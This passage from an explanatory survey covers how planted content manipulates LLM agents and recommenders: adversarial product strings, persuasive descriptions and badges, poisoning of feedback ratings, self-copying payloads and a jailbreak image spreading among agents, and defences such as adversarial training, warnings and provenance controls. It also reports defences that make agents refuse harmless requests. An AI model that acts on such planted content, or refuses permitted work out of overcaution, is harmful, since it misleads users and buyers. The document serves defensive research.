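A language model that recommends products reads their descriptions, which gives sellers another way to influence its recommendations. Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, gave Llama 2 a list of ten invented coffee machines and asked for an affordable one. The model almost never recommended the $199 ColdBrew Master. They then added a string of text to the machine's description and repeatedly changed individual tokens in the string to make the model more likely to begin its answer with that product's name. The machine became the top recommendation after 100 rounds of changes.

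The advantage depended on the order of the products. When Kumar and Lakkaraju shuffled the list in 200 tests, the string improved the machine's rank in only about 40 percent of them. For a cheaper machine that usually came second, it hurt about as often as it helped. Strings developed with a shuffled list worked much better for both machines. Developing the strings requires access to the model's internal calculations, and they are gibberish that a shop could easily notice.

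Ordinary sales copy has a smaller but less conspicuous effect. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that showed an AI buyer eight products at a time. They had another model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buyer, without inventing any features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. The rewriting made no significant difference in three quarters of the product-model combinations, but the gains in the rest were large, up to 23.6 points for a phone cover.

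In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured the effect of single sentences in money, because a share of purchases can't exceed 100 percent and so can hide how strong an influence is. They showed a model two matched products, added a sentence to one description, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. When the prices were equal, GPT-4o chose the product described as a best-seller with over 10,000 customers in every trial, and chose the product with a neutral factual sentence in nearly every trial. But the neutral sentence offset a price increase of only 2 percent, while the best-seller claim offset about 13 percent, or $17 on a $130 pair of headphones.

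The table gives the price increase, in percent, that each sentence could offset for headphones.

| Added sentence | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-seller, over 10,000 customers | 12.9 | 1.8 | 9.8 | 13.4 |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 14.0 |
| Only a few left in stock | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 out of 10 buyers keep it (the other product: 1 out of 10 returns it) | 22.3 | 7.6 | 9.3 | 0 |

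The last row is striking because both descriptions contain the same fact. The experts' relevance also mattered. When the researchers put the audio experts' recommendation on a coffee machine, its effect on GPT-4o was 1.9 percent, compared with 21.6 percent for a recommendation from suitable experts.

The figures combine a sentence's appeal with the weight the model gives to price, so the low numbers for Claude Sonnet partly reflect a strong preference for cheaper products. Buecheler and colleagues ran 113,472 trials on seven models, but used only six pairs of products in each of two categories. A real shopping agent would compare more options and might read reviews. They also treated every claim as true. A buyer has good reason to prefer a product that 10,000 people really chose, but the models had no way to check such claims, so a seller could benefit just as much from a false one.

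Buecheler and colleagues cite earlier work in which text planted on pages made commercial search assistants promote one seller's products and discredit competitors' products. Each seller had a reason to attack, but as more of them did, the assistants recommended all the products less often, which left every seller worse off.

### From a shop's ratings to an AI buyer

An AI buyer also uses signals that the shop displays, such as ratings, badges and labels, so fake ratings can affect its choice even if the product description stays the same. Allouah and colleagues randomly varied these signals in their mock shop. For a product that the buyer would otherwise choose 10 percent of the time, an extra 0.1 stars raised the rate to between 15 and 20 percent, depending on the model. An "Overall Pick" badge raised it to 20 percent with GPT-4.1, 24 percent with Claude Sonnet 4 and 43 percent with Gemini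 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" label lowered it to between 8 and 9 percent.

Position on the page also affected which products the models chose. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product in the bottom right corner 4.5 percent of the time, and about five times as often when the same product was in the middle of the top row. Telling the models to ignore position did little to change this. The effect remained when they received a plain ranked list of data instead of a web page.

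Together with the formula for collaborative filtering, these results suggest how a payload could pass from one system to the next. Fake customers raise a pump's rating, the shop moves it up the page and perhaps gives it a badge, and the hospital's purchasing agent picks it because of these signals. Allouah and colleagues tested only the agent's choice. The models gave less weight to a signal recognisable as advertising and relied on the shop's endorsement, even though an adversary may have influenced how the shop awarded it. If the shop counts the agent's order as a genuine sale, the order becomes further evidence for ranking the pump highly.

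A recommending agent can also learn directly from ratings. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of a travel agent that uses feedback to learn which flight providers people like. False feedback gradually shifts its preferences towards the provider the attacker favours. The businesses that planted recommendations in assistants' memories wanted a similar result, but each link affected only the person who clicked on it, while a preference learned from everybody's ratings affects every customer.

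### Tay

The best-known chatbot that users caused to misbehave is Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Microsoft intended it to learn from the people it talked to. Within 24 hours, pranksters, many from the message boards 4chan and 8chan, got it to post racist and sexist tweets, as Fortune (2016) reported. Microsoft shut it down and apologised.

How the attack on Tay worked is less certain than most retellings suggest. Microsoft's Peter Lee wrote of a coordinated attack and a "critical oversight" but did not explain the flaw. According to PCWorld, many people believed that users told Tay to "repeat after me" and that Tay then added the phrases to its vocabulary. Tay certainly repeated publicly what users told it, but if it only echoed the phrases, the attack did not change what it said to other users.

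### One user's ratings and everyone's answers

Modern chatbots don't usually learn during a conversation, but their developers may later train them on users' ratings. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues asked whether one ordinary user could teach a chatbot something false with its thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The user chooses the question and the rating, but the model has to write the answer.

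The attack gets around this by having the user tell the chatbot to flip a coin and give a true statement for heads and a false one for tails. One false statement concerned the wag, an invented African animal. The user rates the false answer as good and the true one as bad, and the developer later trains the model to give more answers like the ones users approved of. The coin flip is useful because training can't reinforce an answer the model never gives and has little effect on one it always gives. GPT-5 followed these instructions and gave the false statement 43 percent of the time.

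Hillel and colleagues simulated the training on Zephyr, a small open model with 7 billion parameters. They used 2,000 rated answers, 200 from the attacker and the rest from a public collection of ordinary feedback. They then asked the model about the wag without mentioning a coin. When it had to choose between a true and a false statement, it chose the false one 51 percent of the time, up from 5 percent before the attack. The rate was 65 percent if the attacker had added the question "What is a wag?" to the original request. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34 to 80.7 percent. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

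Genuine feedback did little to weaken the attack. With 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false news 73 percent of the time. This resembles the finding that a backdoor in pretraining needs a roughly fixed number of documents. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the malicious ratings all push the model in the same direction, while most ordinary feedback concerns other subjects and doesn't counteract them.

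But most people don't give a chatbot two statements to choose from, and the attack was much weaker on open questions. When asked what a wag is, the model went back to its original answer, even when 2,000 of 5,000 ratings were malicious. The same happened with the false news. In a preliminary test with 5,000 malicious ratings out of 10,000, false content appeared in 16 percent of answers. Insecure code was the exception, as 60 percent of the model's programs left out a check that protects data on its way to a website after only 200 malicious ratings. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact.

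The training method also affected the results. The main experiments used a method that learns from separate good and bad ratings. With another common method, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the reported rates were only 11 percent for multiple-choice questions and 5 percent for open ones. The reported rates don't support Hillel and colleagues' claim that the two methods have comparable effects.

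The attack also works only if the developer trains on users' ratings, keeps the attacker's answers in the data and includes the strange request about a coin along with them. Hillel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 account of an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users as evidence that companies train on such feedback. But companies don't publish how they filter it, and a filter that limits how many ratings each account can contribute, or removes requests to choose an answer at random, would stop this version of the attack. The experiment is a good reason not to train on unfiltered ratings, but it doesn't show that one person could change what a commercial chatbot tells everybody.

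### How scores spread differently from messages

Agents in a network mostly pass on sentences, which the next agent can question, reword or refuse, while recommendation systems usually pass on a score or a learned preference. A rating of 4.6 stars can't contain an instruction for a purchasing agent to delete a file or copy the rating into its next email, which limits what an adversary can do with it. But a rating is also harder to question. An agent that reads a sentence about a product recall could look up the recall, whereas checking that a rating is genuine requires examining the accounts behind it, which often only the platform can do.

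A score also reaches people in fewer hops, because the platform shows the ranking directly to every visitor. The self-copying payloads described earlier had to pass from agent to agent, and many failed at the second hop.

After that, ordinary users help spread the content. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) examined cascades, the chains that form as people retweet a post. Links between coordinated and ordinary accounts levelled off at about half of all the links in a cascade, however many coordinated accounts took part. This shows that the two groups were closely connected, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary users were misled, because the figure includes links in both directions.

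A platform can delete the fake accounts that started a trend, but the people who joined in are real customers who believed what they posted, so the platform has no obvious grounds for removing their posts or ignoring their clicks. The owner of an agent network doesn't have this problem, because they can delete an infected agent's files.

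## Calculating how far injected content spreads

Most experiments measure how often a payload spreads from one system to the next. Estimating how far it would spread through a large network takes arithmetic, much of which comes from research on epidemics and on how groups of people form opinions.

### A single chain

Suppose a payload has to pass through a row of systems, each of which reads only the output of the one before. Its chance of reaching the end is the product of its chances at each hop:

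chance of reaching the end = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If each hop succeeds half the time, the payload gets through five hops in about 3 percent of attempts. If one of the five systems accepts it only 5 percent of the time, the figure drops to 0.3 percent.

Each p in this formula is the chance that a payload survives a hop, given that it survived the earlier ones. This can differ greatly from the average success rate. Suppose half of an adversary's payloads always fool a certain model and the other half never do. A test on single agents would find a 50 percent success rate. But in a chain of five agents running this model, any payload that fools the first agent also fools the other four, so half of the payloads reach the end. Multiplying average rates can therefore badly underestimate the spread among identical agents.

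### Several contacts for each host

A payload that would probably die out in a chain can still spread if each host passes it to several agents. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of trading systems built from language models, uses a simple formula from research on computer worms:

R = k × p

Here k is the number of agents that read each host's output, and p is the chance that a reader takes up the payload and passes it on. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new hosts that each host creates. The number of new hosts tends to grow with every hop if R is above 1, and the spread dies out if R is below 1. With k = 3 and p = 0.5, R is 1.5, and one host leads to an average of 7.6 new hosts at the fifth hop.

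Even then, the payload may fail early by chance. Let q be the probability that it eventually dies out. For that to happen, each of the first host's three contacts must either reject the payload (probability 0.5) or take it up and start a line that dies out (0.5 × q). So q = (0.5 + 0.5q)³, which gives q of about 0.24. An adversary who can try repeatedly would therefore usually need only one or two attempts.

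The chain experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues provides a value for p. In that experiment, 88% of hosts used SOUL.md, which had an infection rate of 0.55, and 12% used other files, which had a rate of 0.17. The weighted average is 0.88 × 0.55 + 0.12 × 0.17 ≈ 0.50, so these payloads would spread if each host met more than about two clean agents.

If half the agents were immune, p would fall to 0.25 and the threshold would double to about four contacts. More generally, growth stops once the immune share reaches 1 − 1/(k × p), assuming the immune agents are spread evenly through the network. With ten contacts per host and a p of 0.5, that share is 80 percent.

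The number of contacts, k, can matter more than how resistant each model is. On a forum where every agent reads every post, k is the number of agents minus one. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* calculates that even the most resistant model it considers would pass the threshold once such a forum had more than ten agents. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the paper takes p from tests of whether a model followed an injected instruction, and many models that follow an instruction would not pass it on.

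Networks often contain several kinds of agents, and a payload can infect a growing number of them by moving back and forth between kinds. Suppose each infected purchasing agent infects an average of three suppliers' sales agents, and each infected sales agent infects an average of 0.5 purchasing agents. Each infected purchasing agent then leads to an average of 1.5 more (3 × 0.5), so the infection grows even though each sales agent infects fewer than one purchasing agent on average. A supplier that looked only at its own sales agents would underestimate the spread.

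### From laboratory rates to real networks

The value of 0.5 for p almost certainly overstates the risk from an ordinary payload. The researchers had bred those payloads to spread among idle agents that talked in pairs, and payloads did much worse when agents had jobs or read competing posts.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) breaks the reproduction number into five factors: how often agents make contact, how long a host stays active, and the chances that the payload arrives, works and persists. The formula's threshold of 1 applies only if hosts act independently, conditions stay roughly the same, and plenty of clean agents remain. Real networks break these assumptions because agents share servers and passwords, owners react to attacks, and a small team soon runs out of clean agents.

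One of these factors, how long a host stays infected, can dominate the result. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes a self-copying attack on agents and projects a reproduction number of 21 to 32. The projection assumes that each agent has five contacts per cycle of activity and that owners clean only 5 percent of infected agents per cycle, so a typical host has about 20 cycles to spread the payload. If owners cleaned half of the infected agents each cycle, the same formulas would give about 1.6 to 2.4. That is still above 1, but such an outbreak would be much easier to stop.

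*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured spread in simulated workplaces and homes. Each user had a private assistant that read and wrote files such as reports and code. The assistants could not contact each other, but their users exchanged the files. The payload told an assistant to remember to send every new file through the adversary's server, which added a fresh copy of the payload. Without the server, the payload lost some content at each hop as assistants summarised it. In larger simulations, the attack reached 60 to 80 percent of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, and some chains were eight hops long.

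Such a payload could grow much more easily in groups that shared more work. Assistants received an average of 1.2 files from other assistants in the quietest groups and 4.6 in the busiest. By the simple formula, the payload would need to succeed with about 83 percent of files to keep growing in the quietest groups, but only 22 percent in the busiest. The attack had advantages that a real adversary might lack. The researchers tuned it separately for each model, and the assistants had permission to send files to an unknown server.

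A constant p can also be misleading because an agent may respond differently to a second or third contact. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), an agent decides whether to share a post each time another of its neighbours shares it, and its chance of sharing depends on how many already have. This is equivalent to giving each agent a hidden threshold for how many neighbours must share the post before it does. If most agents need to hear a claim from three neighbours, a claim planted with one agent will usually not spread, but it may spread widely if planted in several places at once.

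### Agent Smith

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), an early simulation of up to a million agents, shows how quickly a payload can spread when almost every condition favours it. The payload was a single image that acted as a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce something its developers trained it to refuse.

Every agent in the main experiments ran LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that can process images. Each had a short record of its recent conversations and an album of up to ten images. In each round, the software randomly paired the agents, with one as the questioner and the other as the answerer. The questioner planned a topic, and a search program chose the image in the questioner's album that best matched the plan. The questioner asked about the image, the answerer replied, and the software saved the image in the answerer's album, removing the oldest image if the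 album was full.

The adversary's image had to match any plan, so that the search program would always choose it, and it had to make both agents produce a harmful sentence. To achieve this, Gu and colleagues used records of 512 earlier exchanges to make small changes to the image's pixels or to a thin border around it.

They described the spread with an equation for c, the share of agents carrying the image:

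next c = (1 − γ) × c + ½ × β × c × (1 − c)

Here β is the chance that a questioner carrying the image passes it to a clean answerer, and γ is the chance that a carrier loses it during a round. The factor of ½ appears because only questioners pass the image on, and half of the agents are questioners in any round. If β is more than twice γ, the image keeps spreading and the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β, which is 75 percent when β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1. Otherwise, the image eventually disappears.

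A third number, α, is the chance that a carrier misbehaves in a given round, so the share of misbehaving agents is α × c. This share can stay low even when the image spreads quickly, as happened in some failed attacks with a narrower border. Agents in those attacks rarely produced the exact harmful sentence, sometimes because they added words or changed it slightly.

The size of the network has little effect on how long the image takes to spread. Gu and colleagues calculate that if agents always pass the image on and never lose it, infecting a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million.

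In tests with 256 agents that held fairly varied conversations, the image started in one agent's album. By the 16th round, 88 to 92 percent of the agents had produced the harmful sentence at least once, and by the 24th more than 99 percent had. Smaller albums slowed the spread because agents lost the image sooner. When albums held two images, it took about 23 rounds for 90 percent of the agents to produce the sentence in the same round, compared with 17 or 18 rounds when albums held ten.

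In the simulation with a million agents, almost all misbehaved before the 32nd round. The researchers started with the image in 1,024 albums to save computing time, although the caption to the paper's opening illustration describes an attack on one agent. By their formula, starting with one album would have added about 14 rounds.

Each agent had its own memory, where the software automatically saved an exact copy of every image the agent received, so the image did not change as it spread. Because the agents also used the same model and search program, an image that worked on one was likely to work on the rest. Gu and colleagues ran another test in which half of the agents used a different model, InstructBLIP, and almost all of the agents still became infected. But they had designed the image for both models, which an adversary could not easily do without access to the models.

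Random pairing also let any agent meet any other, and nobody looked for the image or removed it. Ordinary written instructions, whether in an image or in text, infected no agents. The simulation therefore demonstrates well how fast exact copies can spread among similar agents, but it uses models that are now old and is weak evidence of how far a payload would spread among today's assistants.

### Agents that weigh each other's opinions

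An agent that hears a false claim may become less certain without fully accepting it. The Friedkin–Johnsen model, which dates from 1990 and originally described groups of people, represents an opinion as a number that changes in every round of discussion:

new opinion = s × starting opinion + (1 − s) × [r × current opinion + (1 − r) × average of neighbours' opinions]

Here, s is the agent's stubbornness (how strongly it holds to its starting opinion), and r is how much weight it gives its current opinion compared with its neighbours'. The average gives more weight to neighbours with more influence.

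Suppose three of the hospital's agents discuss whether the maker recalled the Tarrow. Two start certain that it did not, so their opinion is 0. An adversary controls the third, whose opinion is always 1. The two honest agents give equal weight to both of their neighbours, and for simplicity r is 0. If s is 0.2, each honest agent's opinion after the first round is 0.8 × (0 + 1)/2 = 0.4. In the second round, it rises to 0.8 × (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.56, and eventually settles at 0.67. Both honest agents now think the recall probably happened, although neither has seen any new evidence.

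With an s of 0.5, their opinions would settle at 0.33. With an s of 0, they would approach 1, because nothing would pull them back to their starting opinions. The same happens in any connected group where one agent never changes its opinion and the rest are completely agreeable.

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this model describes groups of four to eight language model agents. The agents discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds and stated after each round how likely each answer was. One agent had instructions to defend a wrong answer. The researchers fitted the formula to the results afterwards, so the agents never saw it.

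Across six models and two sets of questions, the formula accounted for 85 to 98 percent of the variation in opinions. When the researchers fitted it only to the earlier rounds and used it to predict the last three, it still accounted for 77 to 97 percent. The smallest model, Ministral-3-14B, was the least predictable.

The attacker's position in the group had a large effect on how often honest agents changed a right answer to a wrong one. The researchers measured this using only questions that all the honest agents got right without an attacker. In groups of six, the rate was 65 percent when every message went through the attacker, 33 percent when all agents could talk to each other, and 24 percent when the attacker could talk only to a central agent. In the formula, an attacker at the centre also keeps much of its influence as the group grows, while an attacker elsewhere becomes less influential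 if agents listen to all their neighbours equally. An orchestrator is at the centre, so an adversary gains more by misleading it than by misleading a worker.

Giving less weight to agents with low reliability ratings helped, but an attacker could exploit the ratings. In one version, the system rated agents on ten warm-up questions and then kept those ratings fixed. An attacker that answered the warm-up questions correctly then succeeded against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, 95 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent without ratings. Rechecking agents on a random fifth of the later questions cut the rate to 15 percent.

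The formula has no separate term for evidence. Abedini and colleagues suggest that giving an agent access to a verified database would increase its stubbornness. But a stubborn agent holds on to a wrong starting opinion as firmly as a right one, whereas an agent that can check the regulator's records should change its mind when it was wrong. The results therefore apply best to discussions in which agents have only what other agents tell them, as the aggregators in Wang and Mannby's tests did before receiving the original passage.

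### Three reports from one source

A claim becomes more convincing when several sources report it, but only if they did not all get it from the same place. Suppose the purchasing agent starts with an estimate of 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, that the maker recalled the Tarrow. If a report of a recall is five times as likely to appear when the recall is real as when it is not, each independent report multiplies the odds by 5.

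| Evidence | Odds of a recall | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No reports | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One report | 5 to 9 | 36% |
| Three independent reports | 125 to 9 | 93% |
| Three copies of one report | 5 to 9 | 36% |

The copies add no evidence because they would exist whether or not the recall was real. An agent that counts them as separate reports becomes almost certain of something it should still doubt. Such copies can come from circular citation or from several agents reading the same planted page.

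Even partial copying makes a second report much weaker evidence. Suppose an independent investigator would report the recall 50 percent of the time if it were real and 10 percent of the time if it were not. If a second agent copies the first agent's report half the time and investigates independently the other half, it will agree with the first report 75 percent of the time if the recall is real and 55 percent of the time if it is not. Its agreement multiplies the odds that the recall is real by only 1.36, which raises the probability from 36 to 43 percent. An independent second report would have raised it to 74 percent.

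*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) describes a trade-off in choosing how many connections a network should have. An agent with more neighbours can compare more independent answers, but a false claim also has more ways to reach it. Once the claim has spread among the neighbours, their answers are no longer independent, so the extra connections lose much of their value when the agent most needs them.

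Errors that nobody planted can spread the same way. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Jamshidi (2026) had six agents exchange answers for five rounds and studied the false claims that the models made up themselves. The reproduction number was 1.08 on average and 1.21 in networks where a few agents had most of the connections. The average is too close to 1 to show strong growth in such a small group, but agreement could still make agents more confident in a false claim without giving them new evidence.

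### Different models with the same errors

Different models often make the same mistakes, so using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this using the results of two public comparisons of models on multiple-choice questions. In one, which covered 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In the other, which covered 349 models and mostly had ten possible answers per question, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

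Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Replacing a weak model with a strong one may therefore reduce the number of mistakes but make the remaining ones more likely to match other models' mistakes.

Some of this agreement may have harmless causes. One wrong answer is often more tempting than the others, and if the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as sharing an error. The study shows that different models can make the same mistakes, but it did not test injected content, so it does not show how often a payload that fools one model will fool another.

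Shared errors also weaken one model's ability to check another. When Kim and colleagues used models to mark other models' answers, the markers gave less accurate models inflated scores because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. The effect was especially strong when both models came from the same company. The researchers found a similar problem in a simulation where employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers had ranked applicants independently at random, only about 0.3 percent of applicants would have received no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent received none.

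## Ways to stop the spread

Adding a second model does little to stop injected content if both models make the same mistakes. Other defences work at particular points in the chain: when a model reads the content, when it combines several sources into an answer, when one system passes its output to another, and when an agent acts.

### Training models to resist

Developers can train a model on injected instructions until it learns to ignore them. OpenAI does this with GPT-Red, a model that searches for injections. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), training GPT-Red took as much computing power as some of the company's largest post-training runs. In a test against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a working injection in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human testers. After practising on a simulation, it also got a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut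 the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct injections. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injections, it failed a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no sign that the model had become safer by refusing legitimate requests.

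These are the developer's own figures, and they cover single systems, not chains of agents. The 0.05 percent also makes the model look better than it should, because the model had trained on attacks from the same source. For indirect injections, which are placed in content such as a web page or file, OpenAI reports only that the model scored above 97 percent on several tests involving browsing and developer tools.

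If the remaining 3 percent were the chance that a reader takes up a payload and passes it on, each host would need more than 33 readers for the payload to keep spreading. But the 3 percent average is misleading if the agents all run the same model, because an adversary would send a payload that had already worked on that model. Defences that pass fixed tests have often failed against adversaries who adapt. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites one team that got past 12 defences and another that got past all eight it tried.

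An AI system that resists injected instructions can still be misled by false claims. Some companies filter text for malicious content before it reaches the agent, but OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that a well-disguised attack is as hard to recognise as a lie, and that the filter often lacks the context to recognise it.

### Making agents wary

An operator who can't retrain a model can still tell it to be careful, as the warning paragraph about mind viruses did. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) tested how well such warnings stop attacks and whether they also make agents refuse harmless requests. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents and sent one agent a message designed to make the group cause an explosion. They ran the simulation 36 times for each defence on each of five OpenAI models. In a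 separate test, they sent agents unusual but harmless requests and counted how many the agents accepted.

Two of the defences were instructions. The other two, which the researchers called vaccines, were false memories of the agent receiving a malicious request and handling it safely. The memories described scenarios unrelated to the explosion. The table gives averages for the five models, in percent.

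| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 87.1 |
| Instruction to beware of suspicious messages | 87.2 | 52.3 |
| Instruction to work against their spread as well | 87.8 | 60.7 |
| Memory of refusing | 83.3 | 87.5 |
| Memory of refusing and warning the others | 90.0 | 87.6 |

The results behind these averages varied widely between models. With either instruction, the newest version of GPT-4o in the test never caused an explosion, but the share of harmless requests it accepted fell from 91.7 percent to 26.1 percent with one instruction and 16.7 percent with the other. GPT-3.5 Turbo caused more explosions with the instructions than without them. The memory of a simple refusal did not help GPT-4o mini, which caused an explosion in half of its runs with or without it.

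On this evidence, examples are a better defence than general warnings, perhaps because they show the agent what a malicious request looks like. However, the models are old, the attacks were simple, and Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of cooperation. Wariness would do the most harm when an odd message is true. If the regulator really had recalled an infusion pump, a purchasing agent that distrusts every surprising message might keep ordering it.

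### Answering from each passage separately

When a model reads ten retrieved passages together, one planted passage can change how it uses the other nine. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu et al., 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which prevents this by having the model answer the question from each passage separately, so a planted passage can corrupt only the answer based on it. The system then combines the answers.

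If the question has a fixed set of possible answers, the system can take a vote. The right answer is certain to win if

lead among the genuine passages > number of planted passages

where the lead is the number of votes for the right answer minus the number for the next most popular one. Suppose the hospital asks whether the maker recalled the Tarrow, and two of the ten passages are planted and say yes. The other eight are genuine, although some may be mistaken and others may not mention the subject.

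| Genuine passages: no / yes / no answer | Lead | Final vote, no to yes | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 / 1 / 0 | 6 | 7 to 3 | Holds |
| 4 / 1 / 3 | 3 | 4 to 3 | Holds |
| 3 / 1 / 4 | 2 | 3 to 3 | Fails |
| 2 / 0 / 6 | 2 | 2 to 2 | Fails |

The last row shows a data void, where too few of the genuine passages address the question, though none of them is wrong. If the adversary plants five of the ten passages, the guarantee fails for every question, because the five genuine passages can lead by five at most.

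Written answers are harder to count because different wordings, such as "the maker recalled it" and "there was a recall in March", can mean much the same thing. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and discards the rare ones. The model then answers the question from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages again. Under the standard settings for short answers, a keyword is kept if it appears in at least a fifth of the answers or in three answers, whichever is fewer. For ten answers the threshold is two, so two planted passages could get a false keyword through. Raising the threshold would stop them but would also discard true keywords that few passages mention, so the operator has to decide how many planted passages the system should withstand.

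Xiang and colleagues tested the defence on small models given ten passages, one of them planted. They could prove that the answer would be right, whatever the planted passage contained, for 69 to 71 percent of multiple-choice questions and 26 to 38 percent of questions with short written answers. These figures are minimums. When they ran real attacks on the short-answer questions, attackers got the answer they wanted at most 15 percent of the time, compared with up to 97 percent without the defence.

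The defence had little effect on accuracy for most questions when there was no attack, but answers took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long. It also made longer texts worse. Biographies written by one model scored 78.4 out of 100 without the defence and between 63.4 and 71.2 with it.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) argues that counting keywords throws away too much information. Its system also answers from each passage separately, then uses another model to check every pair of answers for contradictions. It keeps only the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other. With a perfect contradiction checker, this removes all planted passages as long as they make up less than half of the total. With an imperfect one, the proof covers cases where up to a fifth of the passages are planted, such as two in ten. But it guarantees a high chance of success only when the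 number of passages is large, so it gives no figure for ten.

If two sets are equally large, Shen and colleagues prefer the one with higher-ranked passages, because it is hard to reach the top of a search engine's results. Xiang and colleagues had refused to rely on rank because adversaries can manipulate it. Their caution seems justified where strangers can edit a page that already ranks highly, as in the attack on research agents through Reddit threads.

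Another successor, *PRA-RAG* (2026), has the model read small groups of passages, which helps when no single passage contains the whole answer. Its guarantee requires more than half of all possible groups to be free of planted text, so the system can tolerate fewer planted passages as the groups get larger. If two of ten passages are planted, 28 of the 45 possible pairs (62 percent) are clean and the requirement is met. With groups of three, only 56 of 120 (47 percent) are clean, so the guarantee fails.

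All three methods count passages, and counting works only if the genuine ones outnumber the planted ones. If nine websites have copied the false recall from a tenth, the wrong answer will win by ten votes to none.

### Labels that follow the content

Tagging a message, as Lee and Tiwari did, shows the receiving model where the message came from but leaves the model to decide what to do with that information. In other designs, ordinary software records the content's origin and enforces a rule based on it.

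Many of these designs resemble a security model that Kenneth Biba published in 1977. It gives every program and piece of data an integrity level. A program may not change anything above its own level or read anything below it. A looser version lets the program read lower-level data, but its own level then drops to match. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) applies this to agents by barring a model from authorising important actions once it has read untrusted data.

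Under the looser version, the hospital's research agent becomes untrusted when it opens the page about the Tarrow. Its report is then untrusted too, however the agent words the claim. The purchasing agent becomes untrusted when it reads the report, so the order can't go out. But the same thing happens when the research agent reads an honest page, so the purchasing agent could never act on research from the web.

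Two designs from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, reduce this drawback by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan. In CaMeL, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, a planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Separate software runs the program and calls the tools. When the program needs a fact, such as a price, from an untrusted text, a second model extracts it. The software stores the result with a record of its source and of who may read it, and checks that record against a policy before each tool call. A web page can therefore change the price but can't add a step to the program.

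*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that lets the planner decide each step as it goes. If a tool returns something less trusted than what the planner has read so far, FIDES hides it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can still use the hidden text, for example by emailing someone a summary it has never read. If the next step depends on what the text says, the planner can have an isolated model answer a question about it, with the answer limited to yes or no. A policy can then allow that step, because a stranger can influence only that one choice.

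Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks with accompanying attacks. They ran it on GPT-4o without the limited answers, which few of the tasks needed. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks, none succeeded against either, after the researchers discounted cases they judged harmless or wrongly scored. The checks therefore provide the security, and hiding text in variables lets the agent complete more tasks when the checks are on. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

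| Type of task | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

FIDES did worse on travel because the policy allowed most travel tools anyway and GPT-4o struggled with the variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks. A better model can't recover all of the lost tasks, though. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy exists to prevent. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that when CaMeL received such a task with its policy switched off, the planner wrote a program that carried out whatever instructions the file contained, and the attack succeeded.

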